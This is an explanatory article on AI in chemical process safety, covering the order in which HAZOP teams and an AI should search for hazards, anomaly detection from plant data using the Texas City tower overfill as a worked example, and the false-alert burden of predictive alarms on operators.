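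GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from those reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked unaided. They therefore added about 8 of the 58 percentage points that GPT-4 had missed, or roughly 14%, compared with the 50% of all faults that unaided reviewers found. This suggests that they kept a little over a quarter of their ability, which is more than Siddique's 10% but well short of 67%. Using this estimate in the model raises the result for drafting first from 68% to about 73%.

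This inference is rough because it mixes a mean with a median, and because the faults that GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. The experiment was also small. Within its margin of error, the draft could have done anything from roughly halving the odds of finding a fault to roughly doubling them.

The record of where the developers looked is more direct evidence. Unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines of code in total, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371, mostly where GPT-4 had pointed. This second group reported more problems (11.8 per review against 7.7), but the extra ones were minor. GPT-4 had missed a serious bug in which a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. A similar HAZOP draft would have many rows about gauges and labels but omit liquid in the relief drum.

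The narrowing also happens without AI. NC State describes an experiment in which auditors found a warning sign of fraud in a data analysis. Of those who had built the analysis themselves, 54% asked for more work and raised the matter with their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it from someone else. A HAZOP team that starts from a consultant's old worksheet may show just as little curiosity.

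Reviewers catch many of the errors in what is written. *For the record*, a review of research on automatically written clinical notes, cites a study in which human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to find. A company whose engineers correct dozens of rows could therefore wrongly conclude that they are also finding the missing rows.

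### Evidence for starting with the AI

The best direct comparison of the two orders, a medical trial, found no overall advantage in having people analyse first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after forming their own. The doctors worked through up to six written cases, and graders who didn't know the order scored their answers. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who saw it second averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

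The result doesn't apply directly to a HAZOP. The AI alone scored 87%, higher than the doctors alone, so a doctor who relied on it usually did better. The doctors also had to give three possible diagnoses and three next steps for each case, whereas a HAZOP team has to find every serious way the tower can fail. But the trial does show that having people analyse first isn't always better, and the case for having the AI go first will grow stronger as models get better at hazard analysis.

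Other experiments compare people with and without AI, whatever the order:

- Uddin, Albert and Tamanna (2024), in *Harnessing the power of ChatGPT to promote Construction Hazard Prevention through Design*, randomly gave some of 162 engineering students access to ChatGPT. Those students identified about 40% more construction hazards. Students have less experience for a draft to displace than a HAZOP team does.
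- *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes 40 security testers in 20 matched pairs, one of each pair with a language model. Those with the model averaged 15.3 findings and those without 5.6. But the unaided group found 16 weaknesses that nobody with a model found, 11 of them rated high or critical. Some of those would differ between any two groups of 20, so the model may not have caused all the misses.
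- Fraunhofer IKS tried an engineer-led method with fixed checkpoints on a small manufacturing case. It took less expert effort than a traditional workshop but found a less complete set of hazards than experts did alone.

Across a wider range of tasks, the benefit of combining people with AI depends heavily on which is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the stronger of the two. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports from the same meta-analysis that when people were stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

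In Siddique's example the people are stronger than the AI, so going by the meta-analysis, combining the two should produce a gain rather than a loss of 17 points. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the pooled experiments used older systems that classify individual cases, and a person judging one case doesn't have a long list of omissions to find.

How people use the AI's answer also matters. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI interactively, even when the AI was weaker than a typical person. In a separate dataset where people only received an AI's advice, they gained nothing on the questions the AI got wrong. A finished worksheet is also one-way advice unless the team questions the model about it.

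Together, the experiments support letting an experienced HAZOP team search first, though less strongly than Siddique's 68% and 90% suggest. GPT-4 wrote the drafts in the software experiment, and newer models would probably include more of the faults in theirs. That would raise A, but there is little reason to think reviewers would look harder for the faults still missing. A plant can estimate its own A by testing the tool on a unit with a well-known history. If the AI finds clearly more than the team does, the argument for letting people search first is weak.

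### One session on the tower

Suppose the team would normally need three hours for the bottom section of the tower. The timings below are examples.

1. **Before the meeting,** someone outside the team gives the AI the current P&ID, operating limits and section description. That person saves the output with the prompt, date and model version, and shows it to nobody, including the team leader.
2. **For the first ten minutes,** each member writes down causes and consequences alone. In the separate-lists formula nearly all the benefit came from having several people search independently, and the loudest person in the room can narrow a discussion much as a draft can.
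3. **For the rest of the three hours,** the team combines these notes and works through the guide words as usual. It records causes, consequences, safeguards, risk rankings and anything it is unsure about. The scribe then locks the worksheet.
4. **For the next 45 minutes,** the scribe opens the AI's list and shows only the rows that differ from the team's. The team questions the model about them and decides on each one.
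5. **For the last 15 minutes,** the team closes the AI's list and asks what both lists lack, starting with start-up, past incidents and the pipes that leave the section.

The AI makes its list without seeing the team's, because models tend to copy what they are shown. In the medical trial, the AI's supposedly independent answer included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it hadn't. This happened even though Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. The team also needs separate lists if it wants to use their overlap to estimate how many scenarios are still missing.

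The team can then run the AI again with the locked worksheet and ask it to look for gaps. This second run may find combinations of failures that only make sense alongside the team's own rows, but it shouldn't replace the separate run, especially if the team is inexperienced. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025), a modelling study, concludes that organisations with the weakest human expertise benefit least from AI that builds faithfully on their work, because it preserves the weaknesses. They benefit most from broad searches only loosely tied to that work.

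A prompt can help with the closing search. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues asks engineers after each section what to add, remove or explain further, and it is instructed to state that it may have missed hazards in a named area. A question about a specific area, such as "What happens to this row during start-up?", gives people more guidance than "Is anything missing?"

### Logging what the AI changed

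The log has to show who found each item and what happened to it. For the tower, part of it might read:

| Item | Who found it | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter reads low, so the controller closes the drain valve | Team, before seeing AI output | Keep | Operators have seen this fault |
| Liquid from the relief valve overfills the drum | AI only | Add | Engineer to calculate the drum's capacity |
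| A second high-level switch stops the feed | AI only | Reject | No such switch on the P&ID or in the plant |
| Operators close the drain valve by hand during start-up | Team; AI called it unlikely | Keep | No evidence supports removing it |

The last row is there to catch correct findings that the team drops or weakens after seeing the AI's list, which a list of additions would hide. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a trial of AI feedback on reviews of scientific papers and defines a "harmful change in judgment" as one where a reviewer correctly identifies a problem, then removes or downgrades it without adequate justification. In a HAZOP, the scribe can flag every team entry that someone deletes or weakens after the AI's list appears, and the leader can require written evidence for the change. The risk was real but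 modest in the medical trial. After doctors saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The team should also record in the log which arrangement it used for each section of the plant. Siddique points out that two worksheets can look identical even when people searched thoroughly to produce one and only edited an AI's list to produce the other.

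### Protecting the time

Pressure to shorten the meeting will come quickly. Chemical Processing's *Can an AI Copilot Streamline HAZOPs?* features a developer whose tool is said to halve workshop time. In Siddique's model, a person finds 61% of hazards if they spend half the usual time on their own analysis and then use the AI. This figure is illustrative, like the others, but it shows why a company should measure what the team finds before counting on the time saving.

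The leader can set the hours for each section before anyone runs the AI, based on how long similar sections took without it, and add separate time for comparing the team's findings with the AI's list. If the team's search runs past the first three hours, the leader postpones the comparison rather than cutting the search short. Time saved on typing and formatting can go back into the search or into visits to the plant. The scribe records planned and actual minutes so that any gradual reduction in search time can be seen.

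People may push for the AI to go first anyway. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They mostly preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But this order can affect what people produce. In *Timing Matters* (2025), writers who used a language model before thinking for themselves came up with ideas more similar to the model's, and felt less ownership of them, than writers who used it afterwards.

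Locking the AI's output until the team has finished its own list is therefore safer than asking people not to look at it. The company could relax the rule for low-hazard sections of the plant, where a missed scenario would do little harm, and keep it for any section that could release a large amount of flammable or toxic material.

After a few studies, the company can test whether the AI is worth using in the meeting. For a randomly chosen half of the comparable sections, the team spends the extra 45 minutes comparing its list with the AI's, and for the rest it spends the same time searching without AI. The company then counts the valid new scenarios, false safeguards accepted and correct entries dropped in each half. If the team finds as much without the AI, longer meetings are more useful to the plant than the tool.

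## Detecting abnormal conditions from plant data

A HAZOP team can record that a level transmitter might read low, but someone still has to spot the fault when it happens. An ordinary alarm compares one instrument's reading with a limit, whereas anomaly detection software scores how far many readings together depart from their usual pattern and issues an alert when the score is too high.

### From sensor readings to a score

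Plant instruments report at different times and intervals. A flow meter may report every second, while a composition analyser reports every ten minutes on a sample it took earlier. The software aligns the readings in time and allows for the delay before a change in the feed reaches the bottom of a tower. It also removes impossible values and fills short gaps. Because this cleaning can remove evidence of a fault, the software has to check for frozen and missing readings first. If a transmitter freezes and the software replaces the repeated values with a smooth estimate before that check, the clearest sign of the failure is lost.

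Engineers then choose a period of normal operation for the software to learn from. The software scales each reading by subtracting the sensor's average over that period and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the sensor's readings usually vary. A scaled reading of 2 is two standard deviations above average, whether the sensor measures degrees or metres.

A model trained on data from a badly chosen period can classify a dangerous condition as normal. For example, a model trained on past start-ups at Texas City would have classified a level above the transmitter's range as normal.

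A common limit for a sensor reading is three standard deviations from its average. A reading that follows the normal distribution crosses that limit 0.27% of the time. But a unit with 52 independent sensors would have at least one reading outside its limits 13% of the time, even when nothing is wrong. Most detectors therefore combine the readings into one or two scores and set the limit on those.

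### Two statistics from principal component analysis

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) recounts that by the early 1990s, process engineers had an established way to detect abnormal conditions, called principal component analysis (PCA). PCA relies on plant readings moving together. When the feed rises, for example, so do the outflow and the heating. PCA finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in normal operation, then describes each new set of readings as a mixture of those patterns.

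Suppose there are m sensors and k patterns:

- z₁ to zₘ are the scaled readings.
- t₁ to tₖ are the scores, which measure how strongly each pattern is present in the readings.
- λ₁ to λₖ are the variances of those scores in normal operation.
- ẑ₁ to ẑₘ are the readings rebuilt from the k patterns alone.

The first statistic, T², measures distance within the model, meaning how extreme the mixture of familiar patterns is:

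T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

The second, the squared prediction error (SPE), measures what the patterns can't explain:

SPE = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (zₘ − ẑₘ)²

A simple case uses only two readings from the example tower, the total flow in and the total flow out. Both average 95 m³/h with a standard deviation of 5. Their correlation is 0.98, so they nearly always rise and fall together. PCA keeps only this shared pattern, whose score has a variance of 1.98.

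| Flow in | Flow out | Scaled readings | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m³/h | 110 m³/h | 3 and 3 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 100 m³/h | 90 m³/h | 1 and −1 | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, the tower is running unusually hard, but the flows keep their usual relationship. T² exceeds its usual 99% limit of about 6.6, and the cause may just be a busy day. In the second row, each flow is only one standard deviation from its average, so limits on individual sensors would not catch the problem. But the flows have moved in opposite directions, and SPE is 100 times its normal average of 0.02.

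Because SPE is a sum, the software can show how much each sensor adds to it, which helps trace a flag to particular instruments. Here each flow contributes half. The operator learns that the two meters disagree, but not whether a meter is wrong or liquid is collecting in the tower.

### Neural networks that rebuild the readings

PCA assumes straight-line relationships between readings, but many in a plant are curved. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings into a smaller set of numbers, then rebuilds the readings from those numbers. After training on normal data only, it rebuilds normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The usual score is the average squared difference between the actual and rebuilt readings, which is the SPE formula divided by the number of sensors. Other networks predict the next readings from those of the last few minutes, so they can also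 flag changes that come in the wrong order or at the wrong speed.

It is harder to trace a flag from these models to a cause. Some learn how strongly each sensor depends on every other. A strong link between two sensors is a hint about where to look, but poor evidence that one affects the other. In *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) compared the learned links with 22 pairs of sensors connected by the piping and controls of a simulated plant. The model detected faults well, but its links missed at least one of these pairs under every setting they tried.

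### Ten cubic metres an hour go missing

A physics-based detector starts from a law instead of past data. What enters the tower must either leave or stay inside:

Change in contents = flow in − flow out

Suppose 100 m³/h enters the tower, 90 m³/h leaves through all its outlets together, and the level reading stays flat. The contents should be growing by 10 m³ every hour. If the tower has 50 m³ of free space, it will be full in five hours:

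50 m³ ÷ 10 m³/h = 5 hours

The flat level reading doesn't match the two flows, so either the level transmitter or a flow meter is wrong, or liquid is escaping through a leak or an open bypass that no meter covers. The calculation doesn't show which, but each of these needs attention. Engineers should also do the calculation in mass, or convert the volumes to the same conditions, because much of what leaves a distillation tower is vapour and hot liquid takes up more room than cold.

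Meter errors set the smallest imbalance that the method can detect. If each meter can be wrong by 1%, the calculated difference can be wrong by 1.9 m³/h, so an imbalance of 10 m³/h stands out. An imbalance of 1.5 m³/h would not, even though it would fill the tower in about 33 hours. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues, 2025) reports flow sensor uncertainties from 0.06% to 15% in a laboratory plant. A 15% error on the tower's feed meter could hide the entire 10 m³/h imbalance.

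These errors also add up. Over a day, an error of 1.9 m³/h adds 46 m³ of nonexistent liquid to the calculated volume, nearly enough to fill the free space. The Texas City data show why it is dangerous to avoid this buildup by looking only at the last few minutes.

### The level reading at Texas City

The transmitter at Texas City covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom of a 52-metre tower. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) gives its readings beside the true level on the day of the explosions:

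| Time | Transmitter reading | Level it implied | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Feed started flowing again at 9:51, but heavy liquid did not begin to leave the unit until 12:59. The operator's screen showed the flow of product out of the unit but not the flow of liquid into it. A running balance would have shown liquid building up for about three hours while the level reading fell. The investigators used a material balance to work out how far the night shift had filled the tower.

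At 13:02, the flow out caught up with the flow in. A detector that compared only the current flows would then have returned to normal, with the tower almost full and twelve minutes left before liquid spilled into the overhead pipe. The software therefore has to keep a running total of the contents, starting from a verified level, and people have to verify the level again before accumulated meter errors make the total unreliable.

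Neve argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* that an AI model monitoring live balances could have caught the discrepancy and prevented the disaster at minimal cost. The claim about detection is convincing, although the calculation is only addition and subtraction and needs no AI. Prevention is less certain. A high-level alarm had been active since 3:09 that morning, but running the level high during start-up was common practice. Operators had also reported the transmitter as faulty before the start-up, and supervisors had postponed the repair. Unlike the alarm, a balance would have shown that the level was still rising and by how much, but someone would still have had to believe it and cut the feed.

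### The Tennessee Eastman process

Researchers usually test detectors on a simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and turns four reactants into two products. The simulation tracks 52 variables: 22 continuous measurements such as pressures and flows, 19 slower composition analyses, and 11 valve positions and flow settings.

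A common version of the data has 20 faults, including sudden changes in feed or cooling water, random variation, a slow drift in the reaction, and sticking valves. Each test run lasts 48 hours with a sample every three minutes, and the fault starts after eight hours.

*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on these faults. The table gives the percentage of samples that each detector classified correctly for five of the faults.

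| Fault | Limits on each sensor | PCA | Autoencoder | One regression per sensor | Network with memory (LSTM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water temperature | 87 | 85 | 86 | 99.7 | 99 |
| Condenser cooling water temperature | 41 | 16 | 66 | 99.7 | 29 |
| Feed temperature | 49 | 19 | 19 | 66 | 21 |
| Slow drift in the reaction | 83 | 79 | 80 | 93 | 95 |
| Undisclosed fault (no. 19) | 42 | 9 | 10 | 69 | 23 |

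The best method overall, and one of the simplest, predicts each sensor from all the others with an ordinary linear regression and flags a fault when the combined error is too large. The comparison leaves out three faults, including a sticking valve, that researchers widely regard as undetectable in these data (faults 3, 9 and 15).

Accuracy is a poor measure of detection delay, but it can give a rough estimate. At 99.7% accuracy, the best detector misclassified three of 960 samples, so it was at most nine minutes late. On the slow drift, its accuracy was 93%, which means it misclassified 64 samples. If these all came at the start of the fault, the drift went undetected for over three hours.

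High scores on these runs can also mislead. The fault is present for 40 of the 48 hours, so an alarm that never stopped would be right 83% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.91. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports a best F1 score of 0.896 among the methods it compares on runs of this kind. That detector probably raises far fewer false alarms than a constant alarm would, but the F1 score alone doesn't show it. A few of the accuracies in the table are below the 17% that a detector would get on such runs if it never raised an alarm, so the scoring may have differed from the usual method. The figures are safer for comparing methods than for predicting performance.

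A real plant runs normally nearly all the time, so the false alarm rate matters much more there than in these tests. If a detector calculates a score every minute and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal scores, it produces about 526 false flags a year. If the plant has five real faults in that year and the detector catches them all, about 1 flag in 100 is real. False flags tend to come in runs, so operators would face fewer separate events, but perhaps still more than they can investigate properly.

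### Why simulator results may not transfer

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real equipment. They ran 30 detection methods on data from a small distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich, which has 34 sensors and actuators. The methods averaged an F1 score of 0.859 on simulated data and 0.532 on data from the real plant. No method exceeded 0.718 on any of the three real datasets, and none was consistently best.

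The gap exists partly because the simulator is easy. Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which even an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 on it. The simulator's faults mostly begin suddenly and then persist, while real faults such as clogging develop slowly and look like normal variation at first. Sensors in the real plant were also 5 to 20 times noisier.

Automatic control hides faults too. If the tower's drain valve starts to clog, the level controller opens it further and the level stays where it should be. The fault shows up first as a valve that is 80% open instead of the usual 50%. A detector that uses only levels, temperatures and pressures would miss this, so it also needs valve positions and other controller outputs. Hartung and colleagues also point out that faults in distillation develop over 10 to 60 minutes. Waiting for more data reduces false flags but leaves the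 operator less time to respond.

Other groups have found the same drop. Arweiler and colleagues got excellent results on the simulator but very poor ones when they first tried the same methods on their own distillation plant. Blakely added artificial disturbances to records from a simulated chemical process and a working sodium test facility, and allowed each of 11 detectors a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Classical methods such as PCA caught nearly all disturbances of moderate severity on the simulator, but detection rates fell unevenly on the sodium facility. The ranking of the detectors carried over better than their detection rates. A simulator can therefore help a company shortlist methods, but it can't predict how many faults they will miss or how many false alarms they will raise in the plant.

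The two studies found different results for neural networks. In Blakely's tests, neural networks did worst on the real facility. In Hartung and colleagues' tests, the best neural network averaged 0.624, compared with 0.562 for the best classical method. The plants and faults differed, and only Blakely fixed the false alarm rate in advance, which is closer to how a control room works. A supplier offering a neural detector should be able to show that it beats PCA on the buyer's own data at the same false alarm rate.

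### Several readings slightly high

A language model can also receive sensor readings as text and judge whether they look dangerous. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested five models on 60 scenarios. In 20 of them, one sensor reading was over its limit. In another 20, several readings were elevated but each was below its limit. The last 20 tested whether the models could identify the type of hazard. Each model answered every scenario three times in each of two formats, for 1,800 calls in total.

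The models recognised nearly every single-sensor violation, scoring between 0.975 and 1. When several readings were raised together, the models almost never gave a warning, and they scored between 0 and 0.21 on judging whether the situation needed precautions. They listed each sensor as within its safe range and concluded that nothing was wrong.

In one scenario, carbon monoxide was at 56 parts per million (limit 70), carbon dioxide at 1,640 (limit 2,000), fine dust at 44 micrograms per cubic metre (limit 55) and solvent vapours at 810 parts per billion (limit 1,000). For substances that affect the body in similar ways, US workplace rules call for dividing each concentration by its limit and adding the results. A total above 1 means too much exposure. Here the total is 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81, or 3.23.

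The benchmark has several weaknesses. It is debatable whether those four substances act similarly enough to be added together, and Iqbal recommends having an industrial hygienist check the expected answers. The scoring was strict, though DeepSeek still scored 0.59 for recommending suitable actions. The sensors were the kind found in buildings, and each scenario was a snapshot with no history. The models were old or small, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models would do.

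The scenarios are still a good test to repeat with any language model considered for plant monitoring. The safest design avoids the problem by having ordinary code calculate the combined exposure, the mass balance and the PCA scores, and having the language model explain the results.

### Where detectors fail

A detector trained on steady operation flags start-ups as abnormal, because levels, flows and temperatures all pass through values that were rare or absent in its training data. According to CSB, the refinery's previous owner analyzed 15 years of operations and found incidents ten times more likely during start-ups, yet many plants would be tempted to switch the detector off until the unit settles. Hartung and colleagues removed start-ups and shutdowns from their data, so even their discouraging results don't cover the riskiest hours. A mass balance is more useful during start-up because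 it holds whether or not the plant is steady. While the tower fills, the operator can check that the level reading rises as fast as the balance predicts.

Changes of product cause a similar problem. The Tennessee Eastman process can make its two products in equal amounts or in a 90:10 ratio, with different flows, pressures and temperatures. A detector trained on one product raises false alarms when the plant switches to the other. If engineers train it on both, the range it accepts as normal becomes so wide that a moderate fault can fall within it. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls this a "blind spot". A separate model for each product avoids it, as long as the software can always identify which product the plant is making.

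A frozen level transmitter can be mistaken for excellent control, because good control also keeps the tower's level nearly constant. Real readings always jitter a little, so a simple check for a perfectly flat line will catch many frozen transmitters. That check would not have caught the faulty transmitter at Texas City, because its reading kept moving. Detecting that kind of fault requires comparing the reading with instruments that don't share the fault.

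There are also very few recorded accidents for training or testing detection methods. Companies rarely publish their data, and overfilling a real tower to collect sensor readings would be unsafe. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first collection of real chemical-process data for training and testing these methods, including records from a running process at the chemical company BASF. Arweiler and colleagues ran 119 experiments on their laboratory plant and deliberately caused faults in many of them. *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (Werner, Arweiler and colleagues, 2026) adds simulated runs to such experiments to provide more data.

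Plant staff can test a detector by replaying old records with a fault added, such as a copy of last month's data with the level reading frozen. They can also replay past incidents, but they will have only a handful. A detector that catches all of ten past incidents could still miss a quarter of such events, because the sample is so small.

Heat exchangers foul, catalysts age and transmitters drift, so a detector that engineers never update gradually flags more normal operation as abnormal. But one that retrains itself every week on recent data can learn the drift as normal and fail to flag a transmitter whose error is steadily growing. Engineers should compare each new version with a fixed reference period and find a physical reason for any shift before they accept it. They should also keep checking the detector's accuracy for as long as the plant uses it.

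### Confirming a detection

A flag means that the readings are unusual, but someone has to establish what is physically wrong before an engineer treats it as a real fault and decides what to repair. Neve describes a case in which an AI recommended replacing a thermocouple, a temperature sensor, when the cause was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the valve still faulty, and the furnace caught fire.

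For a flag that the tower's flows and level disagree, the checks could be:

| What to confirm | How to confirm it on the tower |
|---|---|
| The data are current and complete | Look at the raw readings for frozen values, gaps and wrong units |
| The detector is using the right model | Check which product the tower is making and whether it is starting up |
| No planned work explains the flag | Check for calibration, open bypasses and maintenance permits |
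| An independent instrument agrees | Read the sight glass or the separate shutdown sensor, and check the receiving tanks for the missing liquid |
| The suggested cause explains all the readings | Ask what else would produce the same pattern, such as a faulty flow meter |
| How much time is left | Divide the free space by the current imbalance |

The independent instrument matters most, and it must not share a sensor or calibration data with the suspect one.

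These checks must not delay a safe response. With 10 m³/h missing, the operator has up to five hours, but if the drain valve then shuts completely, 100 m³/h will fill the same 50 m³ in half an hour. The site can set a deadline in advance, such as when the balance shows that half the free space has filled. If nobody has confirmed the true level by then, the operator cuts the feed. The operator follows any ordinary alarm as usual, even if the detector shows nothing wrong.

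## Predictive alerts and the operators who receive them

Anomaly detection can show an operator that the tower's level is inconsistent with its flows. A predictive alert adds a forecast, for example that the tower will be full by two o'clock if nothing changes. This gives the operator more time than the ordinary high-level alarm, and some protection if that alarm has failed. But real faults are rare, so even a good model can produce mostly false alerts, which add to the alarms the operator already has to handle.

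### Turning a forecast into an alert

The software first estimates how long the plant has before it reaches a limit. In the mass-balance example, that was five hours. With 1% meter errors, the true imbalance could be from 8.1 to 11.9 m³/h, so the tower could take from 4.2 to 6.2 hours to fill if the flows stay the same.

Models trained on past data often give a probability, such as a 30% chance that the liquid level in a tower will reach its limit within two hours. Engineers can check this against the records, because the level should have reached the limit on about 30% of the occasions when the model gave that figure. But if an alert leads an operator to cut the feed, which keeps the tower from filling, a successful alert looks like a false one. Someone therefore has to record what the operator found and did after each alert.

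Engineers then choose the threshold at which a forecast becomes an alert. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. For the tower, the software might send an alert only when the imbalance has lasted an hour and the earliest estimate is under four hours.

An alert's priority should depend on how serious the outcome would be and how soon someone has to act. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires operator action. That is a good test for predictive alerts too. An alert that a pump bearing will probably wear out in three weeks should go to the maintenance planner instead of the control room.

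Finally, the software needs a message that tells the operator what to do. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human performance in the oil and gas industry, lists enough time to act among an operator's needs, along with a way to know when the situation is back to normal. If the imbalance began at 9:00, the 10:00 alert might read:

> The tower may be filling. Flow in exceeds flow out by 10 m³/h, but the level reading is flat. If so, the tower will be full in 3 to 5 hours. Check the sight glass. If nobody has confirmed the level by 11:30, cut the feed.

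By 11:30, half of the free space will have filled. The alert should stay active until someone has confirmed the level, even if the flows balance again before then. At Texas City, the flows balanced again when the tower was almost full.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a model checks the tower every hour, or 8,760 times a year. In that year there are two real precursors, meaning conditions that would lead to an overfill if nobody acted, and each is present at one check. The model detects 90% of precursors and gives a false alert at 1% of the other checks:

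True alerts: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a year

False alerts: 8,758 × 0.01 = about 88 a year

Share of alerts that are real: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 88) = 2%

A supplier could truthfully describe this model as 99% accurate, yet 49 of every 50 alerts would be false. Better detection hardly helps. If the model caught every precursor, the share of real alerts would rise only from 2.0% to 2.2%. Reducing false alerts helps much more:

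| False alerts per check | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 17% |
| 0.02% | 2 | about half |

One way to reduce false alerts is to alert only when two checks in a row indicate a precursor. Suppose each precursor lasts long enough for two checks. If the errors at each check were independent, there would be about one false alert a year and 1.6 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of the alerts would be real. In practice the gain is smaller, because a flow meter that has drifted will probably cause the same error an hour later. Waiting for the second check also leaves the operator an hour less to respond.

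There is a reasonable case for accepting the 2%. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, 88 false ones take less than 15 hours a year, a small amount of time for catching most of the events that could overfill the tower. The argument depends on operators checking the fiftieth alert as carefully as the first. HPOG describes an Australian gas plant where explosions in September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day.

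### Fifty models on one console

A company that likes its tower model will probably want others for pumps, compressors and heat exchangers. Fifty such models on one operator's console, each with the 1% false alert rate, would add 12 false alerts a day:

50 models × 24 checks × 0.01 = 12

Two documents set the usual limits on alarm load. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The IChemE Safety Centre summarises their figures:

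| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average alarms per console | About 1 every ten minutes; more than 2 is poor |
| Busiest ten minutes | No more than 10 alarms |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Less than 1% |
| Stale alarms (active for a day or so) | Fewer than 5 under ISA-18.2, fewer than 10 under EEMUA 191 |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when fewer than five arrive in a ten-minute period. These targets are for large plants with a central control room. The EEMUA figures come from the third edition of its guide, so a plant should check its limits against the fourth, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

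One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, so 12 more would add only 8%. Fifty models may still be unacceptable for several reasons, even though this increase looks acceptable by itself.

Many consoles have no room for more alerts. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* notes that meeting the EEMUA recommendations may mean reducing the number of alarms by an order of magnitude. Such a plant would be adding predictive alerts to a console that already has about ten times the recommended number of alarms.

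The priority assigned to predictive alerts also matters. If 5% of 144 daily alarms are high priority, the operator gets about seven of those a day. Twelve false alerts at the same priority would bring the total to about 19, most of them false.

The alerts may also arrive together. If a dozen models read the same faulty flow meter, that one fault could cause a flood. Many models will also raise alerts during a real upset, because the plant is outside the conditions they were trained on. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that this is when operators most need their alarms and when most alarm systems fail. Alerts about slow wear can stay on the screen for weeks, and five of them are enough to miss the ISA target for stale alarms.

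How often the models check matters even more. If all fifty ran every minute with the same 1% error rate, they would produce 720 false alerts a day, five times the target for all alarms combined. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of false alerts per console per day, not just the percentage per check.

### How much time the operator gets

An alert is only useful if the operator can finish responding before the plant reaches the limit. The time left over is:

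Margin = time from the first sign to the limit − detection delay − diagnosis − action

The table applies this to a slow and a fast overfill of the tower. The times in the first row are calculated from the free space of 50 m³, and the other times are illustrative.

| | Part of the outflow is missing (10 m³/h) | Drain valve shuts (100 m³/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the tower is full | 300 minutes | 30 minutes |
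| Detection delay | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Noticing the alert and checking the sight glass | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cutting the feed and waiting for the flow to stop | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Margin | 200 minutes | 0 minutes |

In the slow case, the operator can check the level carefully and still have hours to spare. Even on the earliest estimate, the tower fills after 252 minutes, which leaves a margin of 152 minutes. In the fast case there is no margin, so the operator should cut the feed first and diagnose afterwards. The five-minute detection delay also assumes that the software runs almost continuously. If it ran once an hour, half the time the tower would be full before the next check.

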